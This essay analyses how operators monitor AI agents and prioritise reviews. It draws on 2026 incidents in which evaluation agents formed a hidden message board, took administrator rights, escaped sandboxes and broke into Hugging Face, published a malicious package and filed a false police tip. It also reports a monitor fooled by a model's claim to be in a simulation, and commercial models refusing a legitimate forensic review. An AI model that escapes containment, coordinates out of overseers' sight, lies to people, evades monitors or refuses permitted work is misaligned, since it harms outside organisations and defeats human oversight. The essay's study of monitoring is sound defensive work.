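The review budget for a monitor like this is mostly computing power. Suppose, using invented figures, that the small detectors use 2% as much compute as the monitored activity and that an investigator uses three times as much compute as the activity it examines. A 20% budget is then enough to investigate 6% of all activity, since 2% + 3 × 6% = 20%. If 1% of activity touches critical assets, the operator can investigate all of it and still have five sixths of its investigations left for other suspicious activity. If 6% touches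 critical assets, investigating it all uses the whole budget. In this example, the operator could examine critical assets more closely only if it kept the list of them short, as auditors do with the items they always check.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags something concerning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

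This rule favours pausing when in doubt, which makes sense when the possible loss is large. A pause is worthwhile if the chance of harm exceeds the cost of pausing divided by the loss it can still prevent. If a pause costs 50 and could prevent a loss of 10,000, pausing is worthwhile at any chance above 0.5%. If most of the damage has already happened and only 500 can still be saved, the threshold rises to 10%.

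Up to an hour can pass between the first sign of trouble and the decision to pause, and an agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour could take 1,000 more in that time. OpenAI has since made the last step much faster. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which leaves time for about ten actions at the same pace. Most of the delay therefore comes before the order, while investigators and staff work out what is happening. An hour may be fast enough to limit the damage from stolen credentials, but not from the theft of a set of model weights that takes 20 minutes to send.

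### Anthropic's tests and METR's judgement

Anthropic directly tests how often agents would misuse a critical asset within easy reach, which monitoring of real work cannot show. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models.

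Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and reported fewer sandbox escapes in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). In tests in a weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

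The researchers designed these test situations to be tempting, so the results don't estimate how often the models do this at work. The 3.1% also isn't directly comparable with the 0.01% that Anthropic's monitoring found for certain unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1, because the two figures concern different models and different behaviour, and one counts scenarios while the other counts single outputs. Researchers are much less likely to overlook misuse in these tests than in live monitoring, because they put the credentials and files there themselves and know where to look.

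The fall from 39% to 3.1% suggests that the chance of harm from the same action can differ more than tenfold between two versions of a model. An operator should recalculate review priorities for each new version. But the newer model said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, according to Help Net Security, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement might disappear when the model thinks nobody is testing it.

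Operators can also reduce the number of actions that need review. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures made models reach outside the sandbox up to 96% less often. They tried explaining the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses. They also used the test to tune a system that checks an agent's actions before they run. A 96% reduction would take a model from reaching outside in 25% of cases to 1%.

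In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It followed this in October with an outside review of Anthropic's safeguards, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities rather than the strength of the monitoring, which they thought was weaker than public evidence suggested. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

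### Severity levels in place of asset weights

None of these accounts describes a company that assigns numerical weights to its assets and uses them to allocate reviews. OpenAI comes closest. It gave priority to workloads with access to sensitive systems, and it reserves its most urgent alerts for critical security boundaries. Both are rough forms of asset weighting, applied to whole workloads and to individual alerts. Google DeepMind's plan varies the speed of response with the possible harm. Shah and Flynn would review low-risk, reversible actions after a delay and block particularly dangerous ones before they happen.

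Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. It lists the security of model weights and the review of code changes among its blocking measures, apart from after-the-fact monitoring. Weights and code therefore get special protection without being ranked in a queue of alerts. A change to oversight code that goes through code review is checked even if it looks ordinary.

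A severity level partly substitutes for an asset weight. If a monitor rates an attempt to read a production credential above an attempt to read a test file, people will investigate the credential first. But OpenAI's monitor assigns severity after it has read a trajectory and found something suspicious, and its top level depends partly on the agent's apparent intentions. An operator can assign an asset weight before the agent does anything. Assigning it in advance matters most for ordinary-looking actions, because a monitor that doesn't flag reading a credential as suspicious won't give it a severity level.

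The operator could use asset weights to set the alert threshold for each asset. A human review that costs 1 unit is worthwhile when *p* × *L* × *d* is more than 1, where *p* is the chance of harm, *L* is the possible loss and *d* is the recall. For a scratch folder with a possible loss of 10 and a recall of 0.9, the chance of harm has to exceed 11%. For a credential with a possible loss of 5,000 and a recall of 0.5, it has to exceed only 0.04%. A single threshold of 1% would send people many scratch-folder alerts that aren't worth reviewing and miss credential reads that are.

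Lower thresholds on critical assets would mean more trajectories to review. If OpenAI's monitor covered 30 million trajectories in five months, it covered about 200,000 a day. If 0.2% of those touched critical assets and people read every one, they would read 400 a day, compared with about seven moderate alerts. At five minutes each, that would take four or five full-time reviewers. But coding agents often use credentials for legitimate reasons, as Sophos found on its customers' machines, so the share might be closer to 5%. Reading those 10,000 trajectories a day would take more than 100 reviewers. Automated investigators would then have to do most of the reading, and people could check a random sample of the trajectories the investigators cleared.

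## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about early warnings

Several incidents in 2026 left detailed records of warnings that staff missed, misjudged or kept within one team. These records show how people responded to alerts, which alert counts do not. In the best-documented incident, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

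For a warning to prevent harm, a log has to record the agent's action, and a person or an automatic monitor has to review the record. Someone then has to recognise what it means and escalate it to staff with the power to stop the agent. Asset weights mostly affect which records get reviewed. They don't help if the action was never logged, or if the person who saw the warning didn't pass it on.

### Ten weeks of signals at OpenAI

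OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 traces the incident to a shared package service, an internal store from which agents in sealed test environments could download software. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a short note there asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using a login that OpenAI had given them, until the service had become a message board. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the public internet from environments that should have prevented it. Around that time, an internal team saw both disallowed internet access and an agent using the message board.

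On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the package service and created two accounts with those rights. The next day a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find which ones succeed. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can attack software. They found the agents using the package service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

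Heavy traffic from the agents brought the service down late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had administrator control, and they opened a security incident. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route to administrator rights and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board.

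Between 10 and 13 July, agents found Hugging Face login details already exposed online and used them to get into the company's systems and look for answers to their test. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, took production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

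At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual requests to the systems that grant and check access. At 14:43 agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store of passwords and keys, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring sensors. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, and on 20 July they connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. The Alabama attorney general's office has since subpoenaed the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

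### Where each warning stopped

OpenAI could later reconstruct all of these events, so its systems had recorded them. The table shows what happened to each one after that.

| Date | Signal | How it looked | Reviewed at the time? | Recognised and passed on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Note asking for a missing file | Low-signature | No sign of it | No |
| Late May | More notes, and disallowed internet access | Notes low-signature; the access broke a rule | Yes, by one team | Not to the leaders of the July response |
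| 26 June | Two new administrator accounts | Few actions, on a critical asset | No, found on 5 July | No |
| 27 June | Port-sweep alert | Conspicuous | Yes | Partly; the run continued |
| 4–5 July | Outage | Conspicuous | Yes | The break-in, but not the message board |
| 13 July | Theft of the key that signs administrator credentials | Few actions, on a critical asset | Not before 19 July | No |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related calls | Rare for those accounts | Yes | Yes, after several hours |

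Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, 7,677 of them on the 11th alone, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That much activity makes the incident a poor model of a quiet theft, but some of it went unnoticed for days. The administrator accounts existed for nine days before anyone found them, and responders found them only because the agents had overloaded the service. A single agent with the same rights and less traffic might have kept the accounts much longer.

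One team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the internet, although The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes OpenAI as a whole as having known. By 5 July two groups had seen the message board, that team in May and the responders in June. But the leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the board or its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They closed the route they had found and restarted the evaluations. If they had known that agents had been cooperating and getting online for six weeks, they would probably have thought that closing one route was not enough.

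Letting the evaluation run continue on 27 June looks like a mistake, even based only on what the responders knew at the time. They knew that agents were using an internal service to move around the company's network, which was not part of the test. Staff can repeat an evaluation run, so even a small chance of serious harm would have justified stopping this one. OpenAI has not given the responders' reasons, but agents in a hacking test can be expected to scan networks, and on-call staff may have rightly dismissed many similar alerts.

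The earlier formula for the value of a review assumed that a recognised warning leads to action. A fuller version includes the chance, *a*, that it does so in time:

value of a review = *p* × *L* × *d* × *a*

The other three factors (chance of harm, preventable loss and recall) are unchanged. Reviewing the log-filter change in the first example was worth 5, but it is worth 1 if only one recognised warning in five leads to timely action. When *a* is the same for every action, it lowers the value of every review by the same proportion, so the order of the queue doesn't change. Raising *a* from one in five to three in five would triple the value of every review, including reviews of assets that the operator has ranked wrongly.

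Speed is part of *a*. On 19 July, agents read the secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, and responders began stopping runs nearly three hours after the secrets were read. OpenAI's newer rules allow about an hour between a flag and a pause, so under them the pause would have come by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets. This assumes that staff would have rated the alert as severe and known which runs to stop, but they linked the alert to ExploitGym only later. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt evaluations by type of task or agent.

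### What a test made with hindsight can show

Before the incident, OpenAI had monitors that read agents' chain of thought, but they did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI says the system it had deployed by August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This is good evidence that the agents' records contained enough to justify an alarm. Many agents were open about what they were doing. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and others read the message board, called the activity unethical and refused to join. An agent that did not state its purpose would have been harder to catch.

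The test is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident. During its investigation, OpenAI improved the monitor's recall specifically on the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, so the monitor should find the incident it was tuned on. OpenAI's claim also doesn't include a false-alarm rate. If agents completed 100,000 harmless runs a day and the monitor paged staff for one in every 10,000, staff would get ten false pages a day and would have had to pick out the page about the message board from among them.

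Staff also had earlier warnings than the page would have given them. They received the port-sweep alert two weeks before the breach, and the team in May saw disallowed internet access more than six weeks before it. A page a day or so before the breach would have helped only if it had led someone to stop the runs, and the alert in June did not. The newer rule that staff should pause when in doubt may therefore matter as much as the monitor.

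Hindsight tests are more informative when the monitor fails, because the test conditions favour the monitor. Anthropic replayed the incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards would have missed the case that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model's reasoning repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

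A check based on the asset could have avoided this error. Network records would have shown traffic to the real registry, whatever the model wrote about it, and publishing software that strangers will install is a high-stakes action for any agent. A fair test of either kind of monitor would fix the monitor's settings first, then add harmful cases its designers had not seen to a normal day's traffic. It would count false alarms as well as harmful cases caught, and measure how long staff took to stop the agent.

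### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion by correlating several signals that a language model had separated from daily noise in its security data, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). On its own, each opening step looked like ordinary use, since the agents logged in with valid user credentials and uploaded a dataset, as customers do all day. Running code on a processing server and then using that server's credentials elsewhere is much harder to explain innocently.

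The agents obtained their first production credentials on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face said on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the activity earlier that week, which suggests Monday the 13th or soon after. A few days is quick compared with the ten weeks that passed at OpenAI between the first note and the full investigation. But the activity was easier for Hugging Face to recognize, because it was watching production systems, where a stranger's commands stand out, while OpenAI's staff were watching a test in which agents had been told to attack software.

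The signals were also correlated too late to protect the credentials. The agents moved into several of Hugging Face's internal clusters over the weekend, and the company later changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that part of the delay was in getting the signal to a person, though the company does not say how long any alert waited.

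After learning of the attack, Hugging Face used language-model agents to review more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's material from an attacker's. It then switched to a model it could run on its own machines. An operator that relies on AI reviewers in an emergency should check beforehand that they will read real attack records.

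OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence that identified the agents, and they could settle who was responsible only after comparing their records. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face reported that the address of OpenAI's package service had appeared in its own investigation.

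### Anthropic's searches of past transcripts

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. They involved six of the 141,006 evaluation runs it reviewed, and the earliest dated from April. In each case a model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models got into three organisations' real systems. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed.

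These incidents went undetected because review failed. The transcripts had existed for up to about three months, and finding the incidents took about a day once somebody looked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those built by outside partners. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

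With only six such runs in 141,006, a small random sample would have been of little use. Reviewers who read 1% of the runs would have had a 6% chance of seeing any of the six, and they would have needed to read about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance. Checking network connections would have taken far less work. No run in a sealed environment has a legitimate reason to contact an outside machine, so any such connection is a warning sign, much like the use of a decoy credential. Anthropic says that both it and its partner could have examined the network logs more thoroughly.

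Even a quick review after each run would have come too late to prevent some of the harm. The malicious package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it in that time. One belonged to a security company, and the model then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. The runs in these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had many chances to intervene before the worst actions.

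The search also missed the batch of transcripts containing Anthropic's fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 could not reach its intended target and tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it from stopping. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model then found a password stored on an outside organisation's system and used it to become an administrator. It went on to collect more credentials and read one person's private information.

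Reading a stored password is a small action on a critical asset, and the model's reasoning gave little warning of it. According to SecurityWeek, the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of that reasoning, and raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated party in only 1%. A monitor that waited for the agent to express doubt would have had little evidence to act on.

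Anthropic's wider search in August began by filtering for signs of internet access, which suited the incidents the company already knew about. An agent that misused a credential inside the company's own network could have left no such sign, in which case Claude would not have reviewed its transcript. The search therefore gives much better assurance about break-ins over the internet than about harm to Anthropic's internal assets.

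Review can fail even when a correct flag reaches a person. Anthropic uses automatic monitors to find faulty training environments, such as tasks that reward a model for cheating. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, so models kept training in those environments for longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

### A police tip that nobody reviewed

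Some unintended actions took longer to discover than the break-ins at Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds: Claude models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction on data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on what they could fetch. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and says they had minimal real-world effect.

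Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip through a form, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police system had marked the tip as spam, and nobody had passed it on for investigation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

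This was a low-signature action in nearly every respect. It took one form submission, and Anthropic's instructions had banned logins, purchases and anything destructive, but not forms. A reviewer who saw only the text of the tip might have found nothing wrong with it. Recognising the lie required comparing the tip with the page, which gave no description of a suspect to match.

The table sets out how long each kind of event took to come to light.

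| Event | Date | How it came to light | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First note on OpenAI's message board | 12 May | A team saw such notes in late May; a full investigation followed the alert of 19 July | Two weeks, then ten |
| First production credentials taken from Hugging Face | 11 July | Correlated security signals | A few days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Three months |
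| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Collecting transcripts for METR | Seven months |
| False police tip | 18 July | Anthropic's test logs | Ten weeks |

The delays suggest that a complete log does little to prevent incidents if people read it only when prompted from outside. They can't be used to rank the companies fairly, because they cover different kinds of event and only those that somebody eventually found. After the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

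### Where asset weights would have helped

Weights would have helped most with the administrator accounts of 26 June and the signing key of 13 July. A shared package service should rarely need a new administrator, so a person could review every new administrator account. On 20 July responders removed 22 such accounts that agents had created. Prompt review of the first few would have exposed the agents' control of the service about two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, without waiting for an outage. Copying of a signing key should also get prompt review, because whoever holds the key can create valid administrator credentials at will.

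The notes from May are a harder case because the package service was a store of software and would have ranked low if judged by its contents. It mattered because it was a shared link between sealed environments and the outside world, much as XZ Utils mattered because the login program depended on it. To use invented numbers, if misuse of the stored software could cause a loss of 10, and someone who controls the service has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 5,000 through internet access, the service's weight is 10 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 510.

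Most traffic to the service was harmless downloading, so the high weight should apply to writing. An agent that only needs to install software has little reason to write files there. The earliest file that OpenAI has confirmed agents wrote to the service in 2026 dates from 20 April, 82 days before the breach. A reviewer probably would not have understood it. The team that saw the message board in May had much more evidence, and its observation did not lead to a stop.

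Weights based only on what an environment contains could have made matters worse. Both companies ran their evaluations in environments that were supposed to contain nothing valuable, and Anthropic acknowledges that a test range full of fictional companies can look low-risk. A monitor using those weights would have directed reviewers elsewhere. The weights also have to reflect what the agent could reach if containment failed, including other people's systems that an operator's own inventory would not list, such as a police tip line, a public software registry or Hugging Face's servers.

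Whether an OpenAI model had ever solved a task was a useful clue to the probability of harm. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one of the other 700. OpenAI could have identified the unsolved tasks in advance and reviewed runs on them first. The pattern became clear only afterwards, but an agent that cannot succeed by permitted means has an obvious reason to try others.

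Weighting messages by their content would also have been more useful than counting them. OpenAI looked back at a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the intrusion and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, while serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

The main failure with the warnings of late May, 27 June and 5 July was in escalation, since people had already looked at the evidence. Including an asset weight in the alert might still have helped. "Port sweep in a hacking test" sounds routine, but an alert that agents were misusing the service their isolation depended on would have been harder to dismiss. OpenAI's new plan lists behaviours that trigger escalation, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, and specifies who must respond and who can stop a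 run. Under such a rule, the team that saw the notes in May would not have had to work out how dangerous they were before reporting them.
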